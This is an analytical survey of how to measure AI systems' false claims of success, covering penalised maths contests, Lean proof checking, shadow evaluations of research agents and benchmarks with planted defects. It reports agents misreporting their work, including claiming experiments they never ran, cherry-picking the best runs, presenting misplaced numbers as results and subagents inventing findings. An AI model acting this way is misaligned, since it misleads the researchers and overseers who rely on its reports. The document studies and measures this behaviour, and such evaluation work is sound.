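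Thirty referees scored each solution separately for correctness, exposition and attribution of earlier work. Correctness scores could range from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if its referees' average was at least 0.5. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI mathematics, reports that a wrong proof could score below zero, while a blank or an admitted partial result scored zero. The organisers wanted systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one.

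First Proof (2026) announced the results on 14 October. Only Siege used the option not to answer, declining problems 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10. The organisers' score chart shows no missing submissions for any other system.

| System | Submitted | Declined | Correct | Below the pass mark | +1 if correct, −1 if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
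| MerLean | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Siege | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Humanize | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 |

The fifth column gives an upper limit on the number of wrong proofs, because it would also count a solution that honestly announced a gap, which would score zero, and one on which the referees disagreed. In Humanize's case, the referees found major errors in every submission. The last column simplifies by treating every solution below the mark as wholly wrong. The real scores were averages and would give less extreme totals.

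On these figures, Siege made at most two false claims on the seven problems it did not solve, a false-claim rate of 29% or less. The other four systems submitted something for every problem they failed, so their rates could be as high as 100%. MerLean solved one more problem than Siege, but with the penalty it would rank below both Siege and a system that submitted no answers.

First Proof's own headline, however, gave the number of correct solutions. By that count, Siege's three looks worse than MerLean's four, and submitting the other five could only have helped Siege. A developer who expects journalists to report the headline has little reason to build a system that abstains. Testers who want the penalty to matter should publish the penalised total first.

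A penalty also cannot influence a system that was not told about it, unless its builders took the penalty into account. First Proof published Astra's prompt and the code of the harnesses, so anyone can check what each system was told. This should be checked before comparing how readily the systems abstain, because telling a system "wrong answers lose points" sets a different test from telling it "solve these ten problems".

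Citations had improved since June but were still weak. The referees found adequate citations in four of Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. ProofCouncil runs largely on Astra, so checking could apparently prevent many of these omissions. However, ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, or about $210 per correct solution, while Astra's cost $36, or about $5 per correct solution. Even for ProofCouncil, a third of the solutions had a negative average score for exposition.

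First Proof says that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each answered two more problems correctly than in the previous batch. For ProofCouncil that implies seven in June, one more than the grades show, so the organisers may be counting the solution it lost. The two batches also had different problems, so the rise of two is hard to interpret.

### When to submit a proof

Suppose a correct proof earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and a blank scores 0. An agent that has a proof with probability p of being right can expect

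p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

points from submitting it. This is more than zero when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 1, the agent should submit if it is more likely right than wrong. With c = 3, it should be more than 75% sure, and with no penalty at all it should submit anything that has the slightest chance. *AA-Omniscience* sets c at 1.

If an agent has ten draft proofs whose chances of being correct are 95, 90, 80, 70, 60, 40, 30, 20, 10 and 5%, on average five of them will be correct.

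| Penalty c | Submit if p exceeds | Proofs submitted | Expected correct | Expected wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 3.95 | 1.05 | 2.90 |
| 3 | 75% | 3 | 2.65 | 0.35 | 1.60 |

If the agent submitted all ten proofs with c = 1, its expected score would be zero. Holding back the five weakest loses about one correct result and avoids four wrong ones. Whether that is better depends on the reader. A mathematician who needs a day to check each proof would be glad to see five fewer, but someone looking for one breakthrough, with a program to check the proofs, might prefer all ten.

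The rule works only if the agent's probabilities are realistic. An agent that is 90% sure of every proof but right on only 40% of them will submit all ten, even with c = 3, and score 4 − 18 = −14 on average. The penalty punishes this overconfidence but doesn't help the agent notice it.

The October rule also gives a blank and an honest partial result the same score. A mathematician would much rather have the partial result, as with the four readable lines of the archive letter. A tester could award it b points, say 0.2, if the referees confirm its claims. The agent should then present its work as a full proof only if p exceeds (b + c)/(1 + c), which is 60% with c = 1. This would slightly raise the confidence needed to claim a full proof and give agents a reason to write down what they had learned. But referees would have more to read, and a system might pad its partial results to earn the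 0.2.

### How little ten problems settle

Two of Siege's five submissions fell below the pass mark. If those five were a random sample of all the proofs Siege would choose to submit, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate is about 5% to 85%, so its proofs may be nearly always trustworthy or usually wrong. Narrowing the interval to ten percentage points either way would take about 92 submissions, or more than 18 batches of five, and Anthropic would have replaced the model long before then.

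The same caution applies to the ranking. ProofCouncil's nine out of ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, and Astra's seven with anything from 35% to 93%. Both attempted the same problems, so they can be compared more precisely problem by problem. In the scores that Jiang and colleagues describe, ProofCouncil solved three problems that Astra missed and missed one that Astra solved. If the two systems were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that solved any of those four problems, and a split of three to one or wider would happen 10 times in 16. The October results are consistent with ProofCouncil being better than Astra at mathematics, but they don't show that it is.

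Some differences are large enough to see in ten problems. ProofCouncil solved almost all of them and Humanize solved none. Siege declined to submit five times, while the other four systems never declined, though they failed 20 times between them. That difference is very unlikely to be chance, so the batch establishes that Siege abstains more readily than the others, but not how reliable it is when it submits.

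The systems, problems and rules all changed between batches, which makes it hard to pool the results into a larger sample. Testers can't reuse the old problems because the solutions are now public. The organisers plan a fourth batch for January 2027.

### Obeying a penalty and being honest

A sceptic could say that the October rule measures how a system responds to incentives. A system that withholds a shaky proof to avoid a penalty may still present the same proof as finished work when a user asks for it and no points are at stake.

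This has some merit, since a model may abstain because its instructions tell it to. Anthropic's *Math Olympiad Solver*, a set of instructions for Claude separate from the one Siege uses, tells the model to say "no confident solution" when it has none, because "wrong-and-confident is worse than honest abstain". It also has the model check each proof in a fresh session without the earlier reasoning, because a checker that has seen the reasoning tends to agree with it. This is good advice, but a user who runs the same model without it may get different behaviour. It would therefore be a mistake to credit Claude Opus 5.5 in general with the restraint Siege showed in October.

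The best reply is that a penalty gives the agent a motive to abstain but no information about which proofs are wrong. If the agent with ten drafts withholds five at random when c = 1, it can expect 2.5 correct proofs and 2.5 wrong ones, for a score of zero, the same as if it submitted everything. Its expected score rises to 2.9 only if it knows which five are weak. A good penalised score therefore shows that the agent can tell its sound proofs from its unsound ones, and even a willing agent needs that ability to report honestly on its work.

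Siege's choices are weak evidence of such knowledge. The five problems it declined included 4 and 9, the two that Ansatz failed to solve within its time limit, and Ansatz never solved problem 9. But five problems picked at random would include both 22% of the time.

The sceptic also overlooks that the rules in June encouraged systems to submit doubtful proofs. Such a proof might pass and could not lose anything, so a system did best to submit even a proof it knew was weak. False claims made under these rules are therefore weak evidence about honesty. Once a penalty makes bluffing lower the expected score, a system that still submits wrong proofs either cannot see that they are wrong or does not care about the score. The published logs could help show which explanation fits Siege's two failures, since they may record whether its own checks had found the flaw before it submitted.

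The penalty cannot show how the system behaves when bluffing is rewarded, as it often is by a user who is easily impressed. A tester could check this by giving a system the same unpublished problems in separate sessions, with a penalty of 0, 1 or 3 points, and asking each time for the probability that its proof is correct. An agent that understands the rules should submit fewer proofs as the penalty rises, but its stated probabilities for proofs of the same quality should not change. If an agent calls a proof 40% likely to be right when an error loses three points, and 90% likely when an error loses nothing, it is adjusting its report to the reward.

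## Open mathematics problems without an answer key

First Proof's referees could compare each submission with a proof by the person who set the problem. An open problem has no such proof, so readers need another way to tell whether a claimed solution is correct and new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced solutions that turned out to be old. A year later OpenAI published hundreds of new results, many with machine-checked proofs, but not the reports that would show how often its model makes false claims.

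### Ten Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved, so in early 2023 he began listing the problems, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). He now runs a website that marks each problem as open or solved.

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the announcement grew. An early post said that GPT-5 had dealt with problem 339 by realising that someone had solved it 20 years before. The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that the model had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, turned this into "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and added that they had all been open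 for decades.

Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and wrote that GPT-5 had "found references, which solved these problems, that I personally was unaware of". Weil deleted the post. Slashdot quotes Bloom's explanation that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper with a solution. Weil had taken "open" to mean that nobody had solved the problems.

The false claim seems to have entered with Weil, since Sellke's "listed as open" accurately described the problems' status on the website. Weil's post was false because it called the problems "previously unsolved" and "open for decades". Its phrase "found solutions" is defensible, since it can mean finding existing solutions in the literature.

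In the Bloomberg column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) blamed the model instead, writing that it had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". The posts suggest otherwise, because if GPT-5 gave the researchers references to old papers, it credited the people who had solved the problems. But the posts are second-hand evidence, and only GPT-5's original replies could show whether it ever presented a solution as its own. A tester who judged the model by Weil's announcement would have blamed it for Weil's overclaim.

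### Correct but not new

A proof is correct if every step follows from what came before, and new if nobody has found it already. All ten solutions could have been correct without any of them being new. A specialist can judge correctness by reading the proof, but needs to know the existing literature to judge novelty. Finding the solution in one old paper disproves a claim of novelty, but no search can prove the claim, because the solution may be in a journal that nobody checked. An agent can honestly report only where it searched and that it found nothing there.

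Problems that only look open can make up a much larger share of an agent's successes than of the list it works on. Suppose that 10 of 100 problems on a list have published solutions that have been forgotten. An agent that can search the literature solves 8 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 that are really open. Nearly half of its 17 correct proofs are then for problems that had already been solved.

An agent that works out one of the old proofs for itself and calls it new has made an honest error, unlike one that copies a paper without credit. Some systems in First Proof may have copied papers in this way.

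Finding old solutions can still be useful. GPT-5's references let Bloom correct his list and could keep other people from working on problems that were already solved. Weil's post made this useful literature search look like a failed attempt to solve open problems.

### The October release

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results by an early version of its Astra model, each with a proof that Lean can check. On 21 September, OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a newer internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company had approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board, but they instead set up AGMAI, an independent, unpaid group whose nine members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten.

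OpenAI released the results on 6 October as 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

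In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the release in its first days. By OpenAI's account, the model had fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and had solved special cases of another 27%. Of all the problems the model received, it produced some result on about 9% and a full solution to about 6%. An earlier OpenAI announcement had reported a success rate of 45%. These rates depend so heavily on which problems are included that they are little help in judging whether the newer model was better or worse.

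Leech and colleagues put the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42%. The rest had only ordinary written proofs, and OpenAI warns in its notes on the release that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two used the flawed one's construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more proofs that had needed repairs, which they considered normal for research mathematics. That makes 17 known faults in four days, and nobody could have read all 722 papers closely in that time.

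The three withdrawals also show why counting errors paper by paper can mislead. The model's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, a question about which equations a computer can decide, relies on two other new results in the release. If each of the three papers had an independent 95% chance of being right, all three would have an 86% chance of being right together.

### What a Lean proof certifies

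Lean is a partial substitute for an answer key. Someone writes a formal statement of the theorem and a formal proof, and a program called the kernel checks each step of the proof against fixed rules. If the check succeeds, the statement follows from the definitions, even if the accompanying paper explains it badly.

But the kernel checks the statement as written, not the one its author had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

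for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. The mistake does little harm here, because any attempt to prove the statement will fail. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse. If the author had accidentally added the condition n < 3, no number would meet both conditions, so the statement would be vacuously true and Lean would accept a trivial proof.

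Ruling this out is much harder for some results than for others. One of OpenAI's most striking results states that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard library, so it leaves little room for trickery. At the other extreme, the company Axiom Math announced in October that its AI had formalised the theorem that lists all the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. According to the Xena blog, reading that theorem's statement properly means reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the crucial ones.

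Xena calls the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right. If a faulty definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would pass. But a proof would not expose a definition that made the theorem too easy.

The Lean code may also prove less than the paper does. Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said otherwise, so it made no false claim. But a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" may believe that the computer has checked its main theorem.

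Someone also has to run the check, which can take more memory than a reviewer has. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, Xena's author tried to compile them and his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the result until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The kernel can have bugs too, and AI agents are good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the response to two such episodes in August. Lean now includes four additional kernels, and one command rechecks a proof with all of them. Under heavy supervision, Claude wrote one of the new kernels and a proof that it is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have hidden a mistake in the proof. Rechecking with a translation of the new kernel into the programming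 language Rust gives further protection, because the same bug is unlikely to occur in two unrelated compilers.

For most of OpenAI's results, an error in the formal statement is probably a bigger risk than a bug in the proof checker's kernel. In mid-November, Xena wrote that nobody had yet checked the release systematically, but saw no reason to expect the checks to fail.

Lean also does not check whether a proof is new. The ten old solutions that GPT-5 found in 2025 could all have passed if someone had formalised them.

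### Thousands of unpublished reports

When a company publishes only its successes, outsiders guess how many attempts failed. In September theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten summer results. The company had said the tokens needed to find those ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000, or $200 each. If the rumour is true and the $2,000 covers only successful attempts, the cost per solution, including failed attempts, could be nearer $10,000.

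AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. AGMAI asks laboratories not to test advanced problems on proprietary models, and sets out what they should disclose if they do. OpenAI followed some of this advice, and said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on it.

| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's disclosure in October |
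|---|---|
| The prompts for each result | Prompts for ten |
| A summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Summaries for ten |
| The time and cost of each result | Estimates of computing use, averaging about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | About 4,000 attempted, so about 3,600 without a published result |

The count of attempted problems is a real improvement on the summer release. It gives a success rate, but still not a false-claim rate, because it doesn't separate the problems on which the model admitted failure from those on which it announced a proof that OpenAI then rejected. Two invented models could have produced exactly the same release:

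| | Candid model | Bluffing model |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Solved and published | 372 | 372 |
| Not solved, but claimed | 128 | 3,000 |
| Not solved, and admitted | 3,500 | 628 |
| False-claim rate | 4% | 83% |

For simplicity, the table counts all 372 published results as correct full solutions, but many covered only special cases. Their final papers don't show whether the model claimed only a special case from the start, or first claimed to solve the whole problem and someone then narrowed the claim.

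The model's honesty about its failures matters even to a mathematician who only wants to use the published results, because it affects how far to trust an unformalised paper. Suppose OpenAI's checks miss one false claim in a hundred. The release would then contain about one wrong result if the model is candid and about 30 if it bluffs. Those 30 would be 8% of the total, and nearly all of them would be among the results without Lean proofs.

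To work out the rate, outsiders would need the full list of problems and the model's final report on each one, before anyone edited or selected it. They would also need a verdict on every claim of success, the reason for each rejection, and the number of runs per problem, since a model that tries five times has five chances to bluff. The prompts also matter, as they did in First Proof. AGMAI encourages laboratories to release a model's original output for the results they publish. Releasing the output for failures too would supply most of the missing information.

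A random sample of the reports would be enough to estimate how often they falsely claim success. OpenAI could reasonably object to publishing all of them, since mathematicians don't want thousands of wrong proofs that look right. If it published the reports on 200 of the unsolved problems and 40 of them falsely claimed success, the estimated rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 26%. Experts wouldn't need to check the 160 admissions of failure, and refereeing the other 40 would take about as much work as First Proof's June batch.

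Testers can avoid much of this trouble by fixing the list of problems beforehand. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test in which Bloom chose the problems and every system has the same fixed budget, so nobody can quietly drop the failures. The testers could also get a false-claim rate just by asking each system, before the Lean check, whether it thinks it has solved the problem.

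## Research questions taken from unpublished papers

Machine-learning research usually ends with experiments and an argument about what they mean. Like most research, it doesn't end in a proof that a referee or a computer can check. If a researcher has finished a paper but not yet published it, a tester can give an agent the paper's question and ask the researcher to judge the agent's work. The researcher can compare that work with an answer the agent hasn't seen, though a different answer may also be right.

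### Two questions and six days

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, call this method a *shadow evaluation*. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. The first was whether researchers can describe a language model's persona as a position in a space of traits, and control it by changing the model's internal weights. The second concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical records, and can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the old. The agent had to design a detector for this drop in accuracy that works without the correct answers for the new data.

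The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising methods. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in OpenClaw, a harness that can run models from different companies. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, credit for graphics processors and full web access. It could delegate work to subagents, which are separate sessions of the model, and send drafts to AI reviewers. The team intervened to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline from five days to six and ask for a more readable rewrite.

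The agents managed the engineering and ran hundreds of experiments, but the authors firmly rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the detector paper scored 1. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detector paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, seen them fail and concluded that no such signal could work. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent.

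To check whether OpenClaw or Opus was to blame, the team gave the detector question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It tested its ideas on a dataset that had changed naturally, whereas Opus had mostly made artificial changes. But its experiments were also too small, and it contributed nothing new. Kirgis and colleagues don't report a score from the original authors for this run.

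### Claims that the agents gave up

Before the runs, the team surveyed twelve collaborators. Seven expected an agent to select favourable results, and four expected it to misreport an experiment or lie about it. After the runs, the team read the raw model calls and all the code the agents committed. They found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more impressive conclusion.

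The agents began with marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. The persona agent had planned to announce that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviour, but abandoned the idea after an early test found no effect. A later comparison with a rival method on equal terms overturned its new headline claim, which the agent acknowledged in the paper. The detector agent got a result that seemed to reverse its negative finding, but it checked the statistics and found an error. Nguyen gave the detector paper the lowest mark for quality, but wrote that its "honesty is commendable". GPT-5.6 Sol also recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result.

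Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agent caught all five, but the team had told it to double-check the subagents' work, so the agents may owe part of their good record to that instruction. In their final reports, both agents also cited the most lenient AI reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts, as important context, though the other reviewers were much less favourable.

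In the conclusion that Nguyen criticized, the agent claimed to have ruled out far more than it had tested. Its AI reviewer made the same objection. An overclaimed failure is harder to notice than an overclaimed success, but it could lead other researchers to abandon a method that works. Small experiments increase this risk, because an experiment with only a 30% chance of detecting a real effect will miss it 70% of the time.

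The agents also could not abstain, because the task required a paper. At the original deadline, however, they handed in drafts with a note in which they reported that their own review was a "Weak Reject" and listed what they would do with more time. This partial-progress report was probably easier to use than the persona paper, which Africa found "dense and heavily hedged". Caveats make a paper more honest only if readers can still find out what the agent did.

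### Studies that found the opposite

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) of Carnegie Mellon University examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that automate research from the idea to the finished paper. They invented a task that neither system could have seen in training, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. In one experiment they flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. With 20% flipped, even a system that knew the rule would score about 80%, so a score of 95% would show that the system had looked at the test labels.

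Neither system looked, but both sometimes made up their own dataset, or used only part of the one supplied, without saying so in the paper. Both also favoured experiments that scored well on the test data when choosing what to report. This selection inflates results even if every number is real. For example, if a system tries ten variants of a method that each have a true accuracy of 70%, and scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, the best of the ten will score about 73% on average.

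A scoring step built into each system made the selection, and that step had access to the test results. The selection is therefore better evidence of how people designed the systems than of whether the underlying models are honest, though it misleads the reader either way. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that Shah told a conference in 2026 that the agents had fabricated results when experiments went badly. The original paper's claims are more restrained. It describes undocumented datasets and reports no evidence of deliberate misuse of metrics. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, said the core findings were "worth taking seriously".

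Everyday scientific requests produce overclaims too. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested each of nine models on the first messages of 178 real sessions on K-Dense Web, a commercial platform for scientific work. Three AI judges read a digest of every run, opened the files it had produced and tagged its faults. The most common tag, on 31.4% of the judges' assessments, was "overclaiming", which meant that the final answer overstated the quality, completeness or certainty of the work.

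The judges often disagreed about which runs should get this tag. At least one of them tagged 54.4% of the runs, at least two tagged 26.9%, and all three tagged 12.9%. These figures imply that two randomly chosen judges agreed on 72% of runs, compared with 57% if they had tagged at random at the same overall rate. First Proof's referees agreed far more often about proofs. No human scored any of the runs, so nobody knows which of the three percentages is closest to the share a scientist would tag. All the authors work for K-Dense, which also designed the rubric.

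The judges disagreed, but not by enough to explain the differences between models. They applied the tag in 6.4% of their assessments of GPT-5.6 Sol and 68.2% of their assessments of Gemini 3.6 Flash. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the judges, and it was less strict with its own work than with any other model's. But even if it never tagged itself, the other two judges would have tagged only 9.6% of its runs on average.

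The study most like the shadow evaluation had the worst results. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. Nine models each wrote papers on 15 of these problems, and a judge built on GPT-6 Astra compared every paper with the agent's code and logs. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work it had not done.

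Some of these claims began as mistakes. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then built its completion check from that program's list, and the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete. The agent trusted this result in later reviews, although its original plan included the four missing experiments.

### Numbers from the wrong run

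Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked more closely at the papers that Lee and colleagues had collected. Their study helps show what went wrong, but because it uses the same papers, it isn't a separate measurement of how often agents misreport. The judge had very rarely found overt cheating, such as numbers typed into the code and presented as computed results. Far more often, the paper described work slightly different from what the agent had done. One paper reported 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repetitions where the agent had run nine.

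Of the 53 unsupported numbers in the hand-labelled sample, 47 were misplaced and six appeared nowhere in the agent's files. In one paper, the agent reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as its own method's score. In other papers, it reported the result of a single run as an average over three runs, or a standard deviation as an error rate.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents mostly misattribute real numbers rather than invent them. The count of 47 to six is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a number that an agent had made up would usually appear in its files by coincidence. When the team made decoys by slightly changing the numbers in the papers, nearly nine in ten of these false values appeared somewhere in the agents' files. One paper's overhead factor of 1.57, for example, matched a step that had taken 1.57 seconds. The recognisable mix-ups, such as the baseline's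 score, are better evidence of misattribution.

Other studies describe agents that select which results to report. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite *InnovationEval*, an Epoch AI test in which agents did many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all.

### Why the findings differ

| Model | Shadow evaluation: papers with misreporting | Laboratory scientists' problems: papers that failed the integrity check | Users' requests: assessments tagged as overclaiming |
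|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 2 | 15 of 15 | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1 | 9 of 15 | 6.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | not tested | 15 of 15 | 32.6% |
| Kimi K3 | not tested | 15 of 15 | 31.8% |

The first row is unlikely to be due to chance. If 15 of Opus 4.8's 17 papers were bad and both tests measured the same thing, the probability that both good papers would be in the shadow evaluation is 1 in 136.

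Model generation also can't explain the contrast, because both tests used the same model. Generation may matter elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, the best result of the nine models. But Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are newer than Opus 4.8, passed it on none of theirs.

Longer runs give an agent more opportunities to lose track of its records. In Lee and colleagues' test, the papers that failed came from runs with a median length of 9.2 hours, compared with 2.3 hours for those that passed. However, Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this difference disappeared once they controlled for which agent wrote the paper and which problem it worked on. The shadow evaluation ran for six days, so its papers should have been the worst if length were the cause.

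The choice of judge explains some of the gap. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it passed 12, compared with six for the first judge. The pass rule was also strict, since a paper failed if it missed any one of about 18 criteria. An agent that met each criterion independently 90% of the time would pass only 15% of its papers. But Opus 4.8 met only 65% of the criteria, and none of its papers would have passed even if meeting 90% of the criteria had been enough.

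Reviewers can detect faults much better when they read the logs. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for methodological faults in the automated systems' work. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. Kirgis and colleagues did read the logs, so they did not reach their favourable finding by trusting the papers.

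However, they searched only for misreporting that made a result more attractive, while the integrity check also failed papers for careless mismatches. Nguyen noticed that the detector paper describes one statistical test in its main text and a different one in its appendix. At most one description can match the code, so the paper might well have failed the integrity check. People reading six days of logs for signs of deception could also easily miss a wrong number in a table.

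This difference in standards probably explains much but not all of the contrast. The judge found false claims of completed work in nine of Opus 4.8's 15 papers, and these are more serious than a mislabelled number. The shadow evaluation's instruction to double-check subagents may have prevented such claims. Lee and colleagues also required many specific experiments and files, so agents had more work they could falsely claim to have done. Kirgis and colleagues released the agent's materials for the persona paper, so someone could test these explanations by running a similar integrity check on that paper.

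The original authors' preference for their own answer matters less here. Africa remarked that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". Such a preference could lower a score for quality, but it could not make a misreported experiment look honest. The authors' knowledge also partly served as an answer key. Nguyen knew from his own research that the signals the agent had tried don't work, so he could confirm its narrow finding while rejecting its general conclusion.

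### Questions with several right answers

A cipher normally has one plaintext, but the second question could have many acceptable answers, including various detectors or a convincing argument that no detector is possible. Researchers can also reasonably disagree about which datasets to use and how much evidence is enough. The original paper contains one of the acceptable answers, and a tester who marked all others wrong would penalise an agent for being original.

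One way round this is to grade the agent's work instead of its answer. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from published papers and withheld the results. For the 70 open-ended tasks, they judged whether the agent's work was rigorous and internally consistent, not whether it agreed with the paper. Their AI judge, which could open the agent's files, found 81% of the faults that human experts had labelled, while a model that read only the transcript found 64%. But a paper can match its own logs and still be wrong, for instance because the agent chose unrepresentative data.

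Another way is to agree on a rubric before the agent starts. Lee and colleagues asked each scientist what a successful follow-up would have to establish. Claude Opus 5 turned the replies into detailed criteria, and the scientists made 112 edits. The agents could read all the criteria in advance. No paper met every criterion, so a pass-or-fail grade would not have separated the models. The share of criteria met was 84% for GPT-6 Astra, 60% for Opus 4.8 and 44% for GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. However, this measure gives a missing log file the same weight as a missed scientific goal.

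Weights would fix this. A tester and one of the authors might have agreed on the following rubric for the detector question:

| What the agent has to establish | Points |
|---|---|
| A detector that runs without the correct answers for the new data | 1 |
| On real data, it notices lost accuracy more often than a simple check of the model's confidence | 3 |
| It stays quiet when the data change but accuracy doesn't | 2 |
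| The method works because of how these models differ from others | 2 |
| Named signals fail, in experiments large enough to detect a useful effect | 2 |

The agent would state which items it had established and how confident it was in each. Suppose two agents both establish only the first and last items, for 3 points out of 10. One claims only those two, and the other claims all five. They have made the same progress, but their false-claim rates on the three unmet items are 0% and 100%, respectively. The last item also gives an agent credit for a careful negative result, so it has less reason to present a failed search as proof that nothing works.

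A rubric can't cover every useful finding in advance. The persona agent found that training a model on the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more broadly. Africa thought this was significant, but it would have earned no points under a rubric that covered only the original question. The tester could reserve a point or two for surprises and let the author award them afterwards. The author should settle the rest of the rubric before seeing the agent's paper, since it is easy to decide later that whatever the agent failed to do was essential.

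## Planted defects and impossible tasks

A tester who builds the task can decide beforehand what counts as a right answer, which is hard to do with a question from an unpublished paper. The tester can hide defects in a set of files, as LIGO's staff hid a fake gravitational-wave signal in their colleagues' data, and see which defects the agent reports. Or the tester can set an impossible task, so that any claim of success is false.

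### Fifteen hidden defects

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to find out whether agents admit it when they skip part of a long but feasible job. Each of its five scenarios asks for a one-page brief based on a large set of files:

| Scenario | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores and returns full card numbers |
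| Review of infrastructure settings | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm triggers no response |
| Release check on a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch request checks permission only for the first account |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
| Planning a software team's next tasks | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while failing |

The team registered the defects before any agent started. For each defect, they recorded what was wrong and every file and line needed to see it. They then tested the register by giving a model only the relevant files. The model had to report the defect, but not after the team had repaired it or removed one of the files.

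Twelve models attempted each scenario 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three scenarios that involve code. This left 1,140 runs. The prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. Each set of files fit in the context window of all eight proprietary models, so those models did not skip files for lack of room.

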